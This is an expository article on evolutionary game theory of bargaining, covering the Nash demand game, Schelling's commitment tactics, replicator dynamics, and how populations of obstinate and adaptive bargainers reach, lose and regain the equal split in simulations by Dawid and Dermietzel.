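# Obstinate and adaptive bargainers: when selection favours commitment in demand games

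## The demand game, commitment and selection

In bargaining, two parties divide a surplus that they can obtain only by agreeing on how to share it, as when a buyer and a seller negotiate a price or a union and an employer negotiate a wage. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, has several models of bargaining. In the evolutionary models, players in a large population follow different rules of behaviour, and the rules that earn more become more common. Much of this literature contrasts obstinate players, who fix their demand in advance whoever they meet, with adaptive players, who recognise what the other side is committed to and make the best reply to it.

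### The game and its many equilibria

The standard setting is the Nash demand game, which John Nash published in 1953. Two players simultaneously claim shares of a surplus of size 1. If the claims $x_1$ and $x_2$ add up to 1 or less, each player gets what they claimed, and anything left over is lost. If the claims add up to more than 1, both get nothing. Duman and Trockel (2020), in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, write the payoff of player $i$ as $x_i$ multiplied by 1 when the claims are feasible and by 0 when they are not.

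A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone. Every exact division of the surplus is one. Suppose player 1 claims $x$ and player 2 claims $1-x$. If player 1 asks for more, the claims no longer fit and player 1 drops from $x$ to 0; if player 1 asks for less, player 1 simply gets less. The same goes for player 2. So 50–50 is an equilibrium, but so are 60–40 and 99–1. (There is also a dismal equilibrium in which both claim everything and neither can do anything about it alone.)

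Assuming that the players are rational does not narrow down the possible outcomes. In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) give an example in which Jack claims 90 per cent because he expects Jill to claim 10, while Jill claims 75 because she expects Jack to claim 25. Each reasons correctly from a false belief, and each could hold that belief while knowing that the other is rational. Alexander and Skyrms report that in laboratory experiments on this simple symmetric game people always split equally, a result that rational-choice theory alone cannot explain.

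### The Nash bargaining solution

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) had already proposed a way to single out one division. A player's utility is a number for how much the player values an outcome, and the player's gain is the utility of an agreement minus the utility of no agreement. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the two players' gains.

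Maximising the product of the players' gains follows from four conditions on the solution. No feasible outcome should be better for both players. If the problem is symmetric, the two should gain equally. If some outcomes are removed from the feasible set but the chosen one remains, it should still be chosen. Since the units of utility are arbitrary, rescaling one player's utility should make no difference. To prove the result, we can rescale the utilities so that the outcome with the largest product is at (1, 1). No feasible outcome can then have gains that sum to more than 2, because some lottery between it and (1, 1) would give a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger symmetric set whose edge runs through (1, 1). Symmetry and efficiency make (1, 1) the solution for the larger set, and the condition about removed outcomes makes it the solution for the original set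 too.

When both players value money in proportion to its amount, the solution is an equal split. It need not be otherwise. Let player 1's utility be the share $x$, and let player 2's be the square root of the remainder, $\sqrt{1-x}$, so that each extra bit is worth less to player 2 than the bit before. With zero for disagreement, the product to maximise is

$$x\sqrt{1-x}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $2(1-x)=x$, hence $x=2/3$. The product is about 0.385 there, compared with 0.354 at an equal split. The player whose utility flattens out gets one third. A fair split, in the sense of half each, therefore differs from the Nash solution, and a process that leads a population to one need not lead it to the other.

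Every division is an equilibrium of the demand game. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) gives a second derivation of the Nash solution, from a model of the negotiation itself. It "smooths" the demand game so that payoffs fall steeply but continuously, rather than abruptly, as claims exceed what is feasible. As the smoothing shrinks to nothing, the equilibrium that survives is the Nash solution. *Evolutionary bargaining games* (1991) obtains a similar limit for populations as noise vanishes.

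Duman and Trockel object that the symmetry is assumed from the start. They built a family of smoothings in which overshooting costs one player proportionally more than the other, and showed that every efficient division in which both players get something is the unique survivor of some smoothing in the family. The mathematics is sound, but the choice of smoothing depends on what it represents. If it represents the chance that two claims turn out to be compatible after all, that chance is the same for both players, and Nash's version is the natural one.

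### Winning by being unable to retreat

The economist Thomas Schelling looked for the answer in tactics. He claimed in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school from reading reviews of the founding book of game theory rather than the book itself.

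His example is a house worth 20,000 dollars to the buyer, who would like to pay 16,000. Saying "I won't go higher" achieves little, because the seller knows that the buyer would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit 5,000 dollars if the price exceeds 16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than 21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to the buyer. The buyer would therefore refuse, and the seller can take 16,000 or lose the sale.

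In the demand game, if player 1 is visibly stuck at a claim of 0.6, player 2's best reply is exactly 0.4, because a claim of 0.41 earns nothing. If player 1 were stuck at 0.9 instead, player 2's best reply would be 0.1. Being clever doesn't help player 2 here and may be a handicap. Schelling observed that a skilled negotiator can find it hard to seem "as obstinate as a truly obstinate man".

A commitment works only if it is irrevocable and the other side sees it in time. The bet is not irrevocable if the seller can find the third party and pay a modest sum to have it cancelled. To illustrate the importance of timing, Schelling imagined a society in which saying "cross my heart" makes any offer absolutely binding. If everyone hears offers as soon as they are made, the first to speak wins. If people bargain by letter, a buyer may sign a binding offer of 16,000 when the seller's binding offer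 of 19,000 is already in the post. Neither can move, so there is no sale. Similarly, in the demand game, two players who are both committed to demanding 0.6 each get zero, however much they would now like to back down.

He also considered a population in which only some people belong to the cult that treats the oath as binding, and everyone knows who they are. A member then has the advantage when meeting a non-member, since the member can commit and the other can only haggle. If membership pays, one would expect the cult to grow. Its members would then meet each other more often and risk stalemate, so whether the advantage lasts depends on the makeup of the population.

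### Selection in place of reasoning

Evolutionary game theory gives a way to answer it. Players carry a type, which is a rule for what to demand. They meet at random, play, and collect payoffs. Types with higher payoffs then spread, with no need for anyone to calculate an equilibrium or form a belief about anyone else's beliefs. In biology they spread by reproduction. Among people the mechanism can be imitation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes a simple version: each player looks at a randomly chosen other, and if the other earned more, copies them with a probability proportional to the difference. In a large population this produces the replicator dynamics,

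$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=p_i\,(W_i-\overline{W}),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of type $i$ in the population, $W_i$ its average payoff and $\overline{W}$ the average payoff of everyone. A type grows if it beats the average and shrinks if it falls short. In the version with separate generations, each type's share is multiplied by $W_i/\overline{W}$.

A numerical step needs some payoffs. This table gives what a player earns from each of three demands (rows) against each of the same three demands by the opponent (columns):

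| Own demand | Opponent demands 0.4 | Opponent demands 0.5 | Opponent demands 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (modest) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 (fair) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 (greedy) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose half the population is modest, half is greedy, and nobody is fair. A modest player always gets 0.4. A greedy player gets 0.6 from modest opponents and nothing from greedy ones, for an average of 0.3. The population average is therefore 0.35, and the modest share in the next generation is $0.5\times 0.4/0.35$, or about 0.571. After one more generation it is about 0.609. The change slows as greedy players meet more modest opponents, and it stops when the two types earn the same. This happens when $0.6\,m=0.4$, so the modest share $m$ is two thirds.

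### Two kinds of stability

The replicator equation cannot create a type that is absent. Under the equation, a population in which everyone demands 0.4 never changes, although a single newcomer who demanded more could do very well in it. So theorists also study what happens when a few newcomers appear.

Write $\pi(a\mid b)$ for the payoff of type $a$ against type $b$. An incumbent type $\sigma$ is evolutionarily stable if, for every other type $\mu$, one of two things holds:

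- $\pi(\sigma\mid\sigma)>\pi(\mu\mid\sigma)$, or
- $\pi(\sigma\mid\sigma)=\pi(\mu\mid\sigma)$ and $\pi(\sigma\mid\mu)>\pi(\mu\mid\mu)$.

The two tests come in this order because newcomers are rare. Nearly every encounter is with an incumbent, so payoffs against incumbents determine which strategy earns more. Payoffs against newcomers matter only if those payoffs are tied. In either case, rare newcomers earn strictly less than incumbents and die out.

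Neutral stability weakens the last strict inequality to $\pi(\sigma\mid\mu)\ge\pi(\mu\mid\mu)$. Rare newcomers cannot do better than the incumbents, but they may do as well. This weaker notion is necessary when types are rules rather than numbers, because two different rules can lead to the same demand and then earn the same payoff. In *Evolutionary stability of behavioural rules in bargaining*, for instance, Khan (2018) studied players who respond to samples of past demands and found that the only neutrally stable state is the one in which everyone demands half.

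Neutral stability, the weaker notion, allows drift. If newcomers earn exactly what incumbents earn, selection doesn't change their share, but chance does. Small random changes in the number of imitators can, over a long time, make a rare type common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a harmless example, in which two strategies drift freely against each other but any mix of them still earns more than outsiders do. Drift matters more when some third type does badly against the original incumbents but well against the newcomers who tie with them. The third type cannot invade at first, but it can once drift has made those newcomers common enough. The population may then move to a quite different state, even though no single step violated neutral stability.

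### When every demand is fixed and anonymous

Now suppose all players are obstinate and nobody can tell another player's type. A population in which everyone demands half is evolutionarily stable, because a newcomer who asks for less gets less and one who asks for more gets nothing. But the mixture of two thirds modest and one third greedy players from the calculation above is also stable. A fair newcomer would earn 0.5 from the modest players and nothing from the greedy ones, an average of one third, which is less than the 0.4 everyone else earns.

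Such mixtures are wasteful. Two greedy players who meet get nothing, two modest ones leave a fifth of the surplus unclaimed, and the average payoff is 0.4, compared with 0.5 in a fair population. Mixtures of more extreme demands waste more. With demands of one third and two thirds, the population is half modest and half greedy, and the average payoff is one third.

Alexander and Skyrms ran the replicator dynamics 100,000 times from random starting points, with ten dimes to divide, and counted how often the population ended up in one of these traps. Fair division took over in 62,209 runs. The mixture of four-dime and six-dime demands was the most common trap, with 27,469 runs, and the more lopsided the mixture, the rarer it was. Players who experiment at random can eventually move a population out of a trap, but this may take a very long time because, in a population of 10,000, some 1,334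 greedy players would have to try the fair demand at once.

Fair division is more likely when players bargain with their neighbours than when they are matched at random. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 players on a grid, where each bargained with its eight nearest neighbours and copied the most successful one. The players settled on fair division more than 99.5 per cent of the time, after about sixteen generations on average. A small cluster of fair players does well because its members mostly meet each other. Under random matching they lose that protection, and a fair outcome is more likely than not but far from assured.

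In all of these runs, a greedy demand succeeds only against players who happen to ask for little, because nobody can anticipate the demand and give way to it. Adaptive players adjust their demands to their opponent's. Against a demand of 0.6, an adaptive player asks for 0.4, so it gets something rather than nothing and the greedy player gets its full demand. Against a demand of half, it asks for half and does as well as anyone in a fair population. The economist Tore Ellingsen put obstinate and adaptive types into one population in 1997. If both can spread, does selection favour the adaptive players or the obstinate ones they adapt to, and how much can the obstinate players successfully demand?

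## Obstinate and adaptive types when the surplus is known

Ellingsen (1997) concluded in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* that when everyone knows the size of the surplus, selection favours obstinate players who demand half, and the only lasting outcome is an equal split. Adaptive players can survive in such a population only as a minority, because they would give a greedy newcomer whatever it asked for.

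### The types and what they earn

The model has one obstinate type for every possible demand $d$ between 0 and 1, and a player of that type demands $d$ from everybody. It also has a single adaptive type, which recognises its opponent's type. An adaptive player demands the remainder, $1-d$, against an obstinate player who demands $d$, and half against another adaptive player. *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?* (Dawid and Dermietzel, 2004) formally defines a type as a function from the opponent's type to a demand, so an obstinate type is a constant function.

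A player's type determines everything it does, so an adaptive player cannot decide halfway through a meeting to hold out for more, and an obstinate player cannot back down.

Adding the adaptive type to the three demands used earlier gives the following payoffs, again with the player's own type in the rows and the opponent's in the columns:

| Own type | Modest (0.4) | Fair (0.5) | Greedy (0.6) | Adaptive |
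|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest (0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fair (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Greedy (0.6) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Adaptive | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

In the last column, every obstinate type gets its full demand from an adaptive opponent, however large the demand. The table looks much the same with other numbers, except that a modest and a greedy player get nothing from each other if their demands add up to more than 1.

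In the last row, the adaptive type gets as much as anyone could from each obstinate opponent. It weakly dominates the fair type, since it never earns less and earns more against modest and greedy opponents. Adaptive players still don't push fair ones out, because the two types earn the same when there are no modest or greedy players to meet.

*On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (1992) had already shown that optimisers who choose a best reply to the previous period's population need not drive out players who inherit a dominated strategy. Ellingsen's adaptive players have better information, since they reply to the particular opponent they face, but they still fail to take over.

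### What the model assumes

The adaptive type depends on each player learning the other's true type before making a demand. The model therefore excludes bluffers, such as a player who looks committed to 0.9 but would settle for less. Dawid and Dermietzel point out that Ellingsen appeals to truthful communication without describing how it works. They suggest treating it as shorthand for differences in how firmly the parties have committed themselves beforehand, as when a union and an employer make public statements of different strength before their talks. Later models drop this assumption and let players make commitments that the other side cannot see.

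The model also includes no payoff penalty for the work adaptive players do in identifying their opponents and choosing a reply, which obstinate players don't have to do. Since fair and adaptive players otherwise tie, even a tiny penalty could matter a great deal.

The model also assumes that two adaptive players always split equally. Finally, it assumes that the size of the surplus is known, so an adaptive player can calculate the exact remainder and a fair player knows exactly what half is. Ellingsen relaxed this last assumption in the same paper and found that greedy and adaptive players appear together when there is enough uncertainty about the surplus.

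### Why greed fails against a fair majority

When the surplus is known, no population is evolutionarily stable, but a population is neutrally stable if and only if more than half the players are fair and all the rest are adaptive.

Start with a population in which a share $f$ of the players are fair and the remaining share $a=1-f$ are adaptive. Every meeting ends in an equal split, so everyone earns 0.5. Now let one greedy player arrive with a demand $d$ above one half. It gets nothing from fair players, who won't move, and $d$ from adaptive players, who will. Its average payoff is therefore

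$$d\times a.$$

This exceeds 0.5 only if the adaptive share is greater than $1/(2d)$.

If 60 per cent of the population is adaptive, a newcomer who demands everything earns 0.6 and beats the incumbents, while one who demands 0.6 earns only 0.36. Demanding 0.6 is profitable only when the adaptive share is above 83 per cent. That threshold falls to about 56 per cent for a demand of 0.9 and to 50 per cent for a demand of 1.

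The most extreme demand is the first to succeed because a greedy player's chance of reaching agreement is the same whatever it demands. Fair players refuse both 0.51 and 1, and adaptive players concede to either, so a greedy player gains nothing by demanding less. If the adaptive share is at most one half, even a demand for everything earns no more than 0.5, so no greedy demand can do better than the incumbents.

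Modest newcomers also earn less than the incumbents, because they collect only their own demand from everyone, and it is less than half. The only newcomers who can match the incumbents are additional fair and adaptive players. They earn 0.5 against the incumbents and each other, and the incumbents earn 0.5 against them. These ties are enough for neutral stability.

When exactly half the population is adaptive, a newcomer who demands everything earns 0.5, the same as everyone else. If a few extra adaptive players arrive at the same time, the adaptive share rises above one half and the newcomer who demands everything earns more than everyone else. The fair players must therefore be a strict majority for the population to withstand mixed groups of newcomers as well as single types.

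The same ties rule out evolutionary stability, which requires newcomers to do strictly worse. A few adaptive players can remain in a population of otherwise fair players because they do equally well. Similarly, a 70–30 mix of fair and adaptive players can shift to 65–35 because nobody's payoff changes. Players therefore make the same demands across a range of stable populations, even though the mix of types varies.

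Neutral stability still gives some protection. Bomze and Weibull (1995), in *Does Neutral Stability Imply Lyapunov Stability?*, report that when players meet in pairs, a neutrally stable population is also Lyapunov stable under the replicator dynamics. A small enough disturbance therefore leaves the population close to where it was, though it need not return to exactly the same mix. A long series of small disturbances can still carry it towards the one-half limit, and the equal split can begin to break down this way.

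### Why no other population lasts

We still need to show that populations containing modest or greedy players cannot be neutrally stable. Modest players are easier to rule out. An adaptive player earns at least as much as a modest one against any opponent. Against a modest opponent who demands $m$, the adaptive player gets $1-m$ and the modest player gets only $m$. So an adaptive newcomer does better than the modest players whenever any are present.

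This removes the traps that caught more than a third of the simulated populations in the work of Alexander and Skyrms. In the mixture of two thirds modest and one third greedy players, everyone earns 0.4 and a fair newcomer dies out. But an adaptive newcomer gets 0.6 against modest players and 0.4 against greedy ones, averaging about 0.53, so the mixture is stable only as long as nobody can recognise an opponent.

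Greedy and adaptive players can balance each other for a while. Suppose that all greedy players demand $d$. They earn $da$, where $a$ is the adaptive share, and adaptive players earn

$$\frac{a}{2}+(1-a)(1-d).$$

The two payoffs are equal when $a=2(1-d)$. With a demand of 0.6, this means 80 per cent of players are adaptive and 20 per cent are greedy, and both types earn 0.48 on average. Greedy players earn less than adaptive ones when their share is above 20 per cent, because they meet each other too often, and more when it is below.

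But a greedier newcomer who demands 0.9 gets it from the adaptive 80 per cent and gets nothing from the others, so it earns 0.72. If players of that type displace the ones who demand 0.6, the new balance is 20 per cent adaptive and 80 per cent greedy, and everyone earns 0.18. A player who demands the whole surplus does better still. Each increase in greed benefits the first players to try it but leaves the population as a whole worse off, and the process continues until everyone demands the whole surplus and gets nothing.

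That last state is the dismal equilibrium of the demand game, and a lone adaptive newcomer earns nothing in it either. (Had the others demanded slightly less, say 0.95, it would have got the remaining 0.05.) Several newcomers can break the deadlock because they also meet each other. Suppose 2 per cent of the players become fair. A fair player gets half when it meets another fair player and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.01. The greedy players still get nothing from anyone, so the fair players increase.

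If adaptive newcomers made up two per cent of the population, they too would earn 0.01 on average, from meetings with one another. But each greedy player would take the whole surplus from every adaptive player it met and would earn 0.02 on average, so the greedy players would outgrow the newcomers. Displacing the greedy players takes newcomers who refuse to accept less than half.

### Who bears the cost of deterring greed

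The three types in this last example can be solved completely under the replicator dynamics. Let $f$, $a$ and $g$ be the shares of fair players, adaptive players and players who demand everything. Fair and adaptive players both earn nothing from the greedy ones and half from everyone else, so their average payoffs are the same:

$$W_{\text{fair}}=W_{\text{adaptive}}=\frac{f+a}{2},\qquad W_{\text{greedy}}=a.$$

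Since fair and adaptive players earn the same, the ratio between their numbers never changes. The share of greedy players declines if $(f+a)/2$ is greater than $a$, that is, if fair players outnumber adaptive ones. The number of greedy players does not affect this comparison. In a population that is 6 per cent fair, 4 per cent adaptive and 90 per cent greedy, greedy players earn 0.04 and the others earn 0.05, so greedy players slowly die out and leave a population that is 60 per cent fair and 40 per cent adaptive. With 4 per cent fair and 6 per cent adaptive instead, greedy players earn 0.06 while the others still earn 0.05, so greedy players take over.

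(If fair and adaptive players are exactly equal in number, all three types earn the same and the population can stay where it is. A few extra fair players are enough to upset the balance, so this is not a neutrally stable state either.)

Carpenter (2002), in *Evolutionary Models of Bargaining*, compared simulated populations with the predictions of the replicator dynamics, and one of the variants followed Ellingsen's set-up. According to Dawid and Dermietzel, the simulations used 1,000 agents with no mutation and made each type's share in the next period proportional to its current payoff. Carpenter found that such a population needs a minimum share of fair players to reach the equal split. In the simplest case, the calculation above shows that this is because greedy players can do well before selection removes them if too many players are adaptive at the start.

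*Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) arrives at the same three stances without evolution, in a model where two calculating players bargain repeatedly. It constructs equilibria in which each player only ever commits to everything, commits to half or stays flexible. When the current division is equal, each player commits to half with a probability close to one. The setting differs from Ellingsen's in many ways, but in both, an equal division goes with firm demands for half.

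When the greedy players demand less than everything, fair and adaptive players no longer earn the same. Suppose 60 per cent of the population is fair, 35 per cent is adaptive and 5 per cent is greedy, with a greedy demand of 0.6. The greedy players earn 0.21 and are dying out. Fair players earn 0.475, while adaptive players earn 0.495 because they accept 0.4 from each greedy opponent, against whom a fair player would get nothing. After one generation, the greedy share has fallen to about 2 per cent, and there are 61 adaptive players for every 100 fair ones, up from 58.

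The adaptive players free-ride on the fair players. A population keeps greedy players out because enough of its members would rather have no deal than a bad one, and each of those members forgoes 0.4 whenever it meets a greedy opponent. Adaptive players concede and keep the 0.4, while also benefiting from the equal splits that the fair players' stubbornness protects. Fair players resemble people who report every petty theft at some inconvenience to themselves, which also benefits neighbours who don't bother.

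Adaptive players also do better than fair ones against modest newcomers, since an adaptive player takes 0.6 from an opponent who asks for 0.4, while a fair player takes only 0.5. So almost any stray type gives adaptive players a small advantage over fair ones, except a player who demands everything and leaves nothing for the other player. If too many players become adaptive, they remove the protection on which this advantage depends.

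In the extreme case of an entirely adaptive population, all players split equally and waste nothing. But a single player who demanded everything would earn 1 against them, while they earn 0.5 against each other. Banerjee and Weibull (1993), in *Evolutionary Selection with Discriminating Players*, studied a general model in which players condition their behaviour on an observable characteristic of the opponent. They found that efficient equilibria may be unstable in such populations, and that inefficient ones may be weakly stable.

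### Which mixtures are Nash equilibria?

Dawid and Dermietzel write that any population made up only of fair and adaptive players is a Nash equilibrium, and that the neutrally stable ones are those in which fair players are a majority. The claim about neutral stability is right, but the claim about Nash equilibria is too broad. If 60 per cent of the players are adaptive, a fair player can raise its payoff from 0.5 to 0.6 by demanding everything. The gain from switching to this demand is even larger in an entirely adaptive population.

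In Dawid and Dermietzel's version of the game, when two demands leave something over, the players share the whole surplus in proportion to their demands. This different payoff rule doesn't matter here, because an adaptive player demands 0 against a player who demands 1, and the proportional rule then gives the whole surplus to the player who demanded 1. Their version also allows a demand of 1, so a player can switch to it.

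The simulations use a population of 100. If 50 players are fair and 50 are adaptive, a fair player meets each of the other 99 with equal probability, and 50 of those are adaptive. Switching to demanding everything would therefore earn 50/99, or about 0.505, slightly more than the one half a fair player gets. With 51 fair players and 49 adaptive ones, switching would earn only 49/99, which is less than one half. The mixture is therefore a Nash equilibrium only when at least 51 players are fair. In a very large population, the condition is that at least half are fair.

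Requiring neutral stability therefore rules out hardly any of the fair and adaptive mixtures that are Nash equilibria. Most of the excluded mixtures are not Nash equilibria, because one player could gain by demanding everything. The slip does not affect Dawid and Dermietzel's simulations, which calculate payoffs directly and in which greedy players do exploit an excess of adaptive ones.

### Demanding half and refusing less than half

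A fair player, as defined so far, demands exactly half. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper, *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen 1995), instead describes the fair strategy as accepting any share of at least half and rejecting anything smaller. These rules differ in everyday bargaining, so if a buyer offers 600 dollars for a bicycle, a seller who will take exactly 500 turns it down, while a seller who won't take less than 500 accepts.

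Both commitments end in no deal against a greedy opponent and in an equal split against another fair player or an adaptive one. The one-half threshold depends only on these meetings, so it holds under either definition.

The difference appears when a fair player meets a modest one. If the modest player firmly demands 0.4, a player committed to a demand of half gets 0.5, and the remaining 0.1 is wasted. A player committed to a minimum of half can take 0.6. An adaptive player would also take 0.6, so the adaptive type loses its advantage over the fair type against modest players and keeps it only against greedy players who leave part of the surplus unclaimed. The proportional rule that Dawid and Dermietzel use gives the fair player 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, which is between the two.

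If the modest player is also committed to a minimum, the model needs another rule to allocate what is left once both minimums are met. For example, players who insist on at least 0.5 and at least 0.4 leave 0.1 unclaimed. If the fair player gets it, the modest player earns 0.4 and selection removes the modest type. If the modest player gets it, both earn half, and players with a low minimum can become more common by chance in a population that still looks fair. Those players would concede 0.6 to a greedy newcomer, so whether greedy players can enter depends on the number of all players who would accept less than half, not just the adaptive ones.

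A player with a minimum acceptable share can also adjust its demand to each opponent. For example, a player could identify each opponent, take 0.6 from one who demands 0.4, and refuse anything below half. It would earn as much as an adaptive player against everyone except greedy players, and deter greed as well as a fair player does. It is neither obstinate, since its demand varies with the opponent, nor adaptive, since refusing 0.4 from a greedy player is not a best reply. Its refusal is a conditional commitment, a rule that makes a player's acceptance depend on what the other side has committed to. Refusing less than half protects the equal split, and a fixed demand is only one way to do that.

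### When two adaptive players meet

Khan also points out that, as Ellingsen defines them, adaptive agents respond only to obstinate agents and not to each other. When two adaptive agents meet, each demands half.

An assumption of this kind is unavoidable. An adaptive player makes the best reply to its opponent's demand, but if the opponent is also waiting to reply, neither has a demand to reply to. Requiring the two demands to be best replies to each other just gives the original demand game, which has many equilibria, so the model has to specify which one the players reach.

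*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* studies a broader class of symmetric games and also lets players with fixed actions meet players who make best replies. It assumes that two best-replying players reach the equilibrium of the game between them, which is natural when that equilibrium is unique. The demand game has no unique equilibrium, so Ellingsen had to stipulate what happens when two such players meet. Without a penalty for complexity, the broader model gives a result similar to Ellingsen's, with several neutrally stable strategies and no evolutionarily stable one.

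The calculations above assume that two adaptive players split the surplus equally, but they require only that each player average half. If the players instead divided it 70–30, with a coin toss to decide who got the larger share, each would still average 0.5 and the calculations would not change. Two players of the same type, in the same position, can't average more than half each, because there is no more to share. By giving them exactly half, Ellingsen assumes that adaptive players never waste any of the surplus when they meet.

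That assumption matters. Suppose that two adaptive players fail to agree one time in ten, so that each averages 0.45 from such a meeting. They still get half from fair players. In a population that is 90 per cent fair and 10 per cent adaptive, fair players earn 0.5 and adaptive players earn 0.495, so the adaptive players decline. An entirely fair population is then evolutionarily stable. Adaptive newcomers earn as much as fair players against incumbents but less against each other, while modest and greedy newcomers earn less than fair players even against incumbents.

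The same reasoning applies if adaptive players fail to agree one time in a thousand. So the conclusion that no population is evolutionarily stable depends on adaptive players coordinating perfectly with each other, although the idea of a best reply doesn't determine how they behave when they meet. Their disadvantage is very small when they are rare, because they seldom meet. If they made up 1 per cent of the population and failed to agree in one meeting out of ten, they would earn 0.4995 instead of 0.5. In a population of modest size, chance could easily outweigh such a difference for a long time.

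## How the equal split breaks down and returns

A fair majority protects the equal split against a small disturbance, but in populations where players constantly experiment, the disturbances never stop. In Dawid and Dermietzel's simulations of such populations, the equal split formed and lasted for a long time, then collapsed into almost universal disagreement, and later formed again.

### A population that keeps experimenting

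Each simulated population has 100 agents. An agent is either adaptive or obstinate. There are eleven obstinate types, one for each demand from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and at the start all twelve types are equally likely. In every period the agents pair off at random and bargain once. A run lasts 50,000 periods.

From time to time an agent reconsiders its type by looking at what others have earned since the last update. Dawid and Dermietzel tried two ways of copying. Under proportional selection, the agent copies one member of the population, chosen with probability proportional to average payoff. Under tournament selection, the agent observes a random group and copies whoever earned most in it. The larger the group, the stronger the selection pressure, so even a small difference in payoffs decides which type agents copy. After each update, the agent has a 1 per cent chance of mutating to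 a type drawn at random from the twelve.

Dawid and Dermietzel first left out the adaptive type. Almost everyone soon demanded half and continued to do so, both under proportional selection and when all agents copied the single best performer. Noise alone therefore does not break down the equal split, and may even favour it. These populations avoided the wasteful mixtures in which many of Alexander and Skyrms's mutation-free populations got stuck, presumably because steady mutation among only 100 agents can move a population out of such a mixture.

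With the adaptive type included, the equal split repeatedly broke down and returned. The number and length of the breakdowns varied a good deal from run to run, but the overall pattern was very robust.

### One collapse, step by step

In a representative run with proportional selection, where all agents updated together every 50 periods, the equal split emerged early. The number of fair players then varied widely, but average demands stayed close to half because many of the players who stopped being fair became adaptive, and adaptive players split equally with fair ones.

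Shortly before period 20,000, a large group of players switched from fair to adaptive. A few mutations had produced the first adaptive players, and some other players briefly demanded only 0.2. Under the proportional payoff rule, a fair player gets 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, from such an opponent, while an adaptive player gets 0.8. If 5 per cent of the population demands 0.2, adaptive players earn 0.515 on average and fair players 0.511.

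That advantage is very small, and much of the adaptive players' growth was due to chance. When everyone earns half, the expected share of adaptive players is the same after an update as before it. A lone adaptive mutant is 1 per cent of the population, so its type must have a 2 per cent chance of growing to half the population before dying out, because 2 per cent of one half is 1 per cent. A run with an update every 50 periods has 1,000 updates and about 1,000 mutations, of which about 83 produce an adaptive player. Adaptive players would therefore be expected to reach half the population by chance once or twice in a run, even without help from modest players.

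At about period 23,000, mutation produced a small group of players who demanded everything. They did very well because so many of their opponents were adaptive, and they spread quickly until both the fair and the adaptive players had disappeared. Only the adaptive players would agree to such a demand, so without them nearly every meeting ended without a deal, and the average payoff fell close to zero.

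The recovery was slow and had several false starts. When almost everyone earns nothing, any two types that can agree with each other have an advantage, so for a while the population consisted of players who demanded more than half and players who demanded the remainder. With demands of 0.2 and 0.8, for example, the proportional payoff rule gives both types 0.32 when 40 per cent of the players demand 0.2. A fair newcomer would earn only 0.29, but an adaptive one would earn 0.44. Adaptive players therefore returned first, which made demanding everything profitable again, and another breakdown followed.

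This went on for almost 10,000 periods. Eventually a population of fair players emerged from one of the breakdowns, and the equal split lasted until the end of the run.

### Why greed escalates

Greedy players don't have to demand everything at once for a population to end up there. When all greedy players demand $d$, they earn the same as adaptive players if the adaptive share is $2(1-d)$, as calculated earlier. The greedy share is then $2d-1$. A greedy player gets $d$ from each adaptive opponent and nothing from the others, so the average payoff in the population is

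$$d\times 2(1-d)=2d(1-d).$$

No such balance lasts. A newcomer with a higher demand $d'$ reaches agreement with exactly the same opponents, the adaptive ones, and gets more from each of them. It earns $2d'(1-d)$, which is always greater than $2d(1-d)$. The following table shows what happens at each step on the grid of demands that Dawid and Dermietzel used:

| Greedy demand | Greedy share at balance | Average payoff | Newcomer who demands 0.1 more | Fair newcomer |
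|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The last column helps to explain why the escalation goes so far before the equal split returns. A fair newcomer earns half from each adaptive opponent and nothing from the greedy ones, which comes to $1-d$. This is less than the incumbents earn at every balance in the table, so a few fair players cannot stop the escalation halfway. They can spread from small numbers only when hardly any adaptive players are left for the greedy ones to exploit.

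Mutation can also skip steps. In the population of the top row, a newcomer who demands the whole surplus earns 0.8, more than a newcomer who demands 0.7. In the run described above, the population went straight from an equal split to demanding the whole surplus.

### The effect of selection pressure

In a run where every agent copied the best performer among all 100, there were more breakdowns than under proportional selection, but they were much shorter. One might expect the larger number, since stronger selection spreads a successful greedy type faster.

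Both effects arise because copying the best makes the population nearly uniform at every update. If everyone is fair, two simultaneous mutations, one to the adaptive type and one to a modest type, can turn the whole population adaptive. The two mutants have to meet before the next update, and the adaptive one still needs some luck, because a fair player who happens to meet a player demanding 0.2 twice gains 0.43 in total over its usual payoff, while an adaptive player who meets it once gains only 0.3. The first greedy mutant then takes over the wholly adaptive population. During a breakdown, the population jumps quickly from one uniform demand to another. All of these states except the fair one are highly unstable, so the population soon reaches the fair one and stays there.

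To find out which effect matters more, Dawid and Dermietzel ran the model 20 times in each of twelve settings with tournament selection. They measured how far demands were from half, averaged over all agents and periods. This deviation would be 0.5 if everyone always demanded everything.

| Updating | Each agent observes 5 | Observes 30 | Observes 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together, every 50 periods | 0.219 | 0.083 | 0.033 |
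| All together, every 5 periods | 0.089 | 0.077 | 0.050 |
| Independently, every 50 periods on average | 0.156 | 0.169 | 0.083 |
| Independently, every 5 periods on average | 0.131 | 0.073 | 0.041 |

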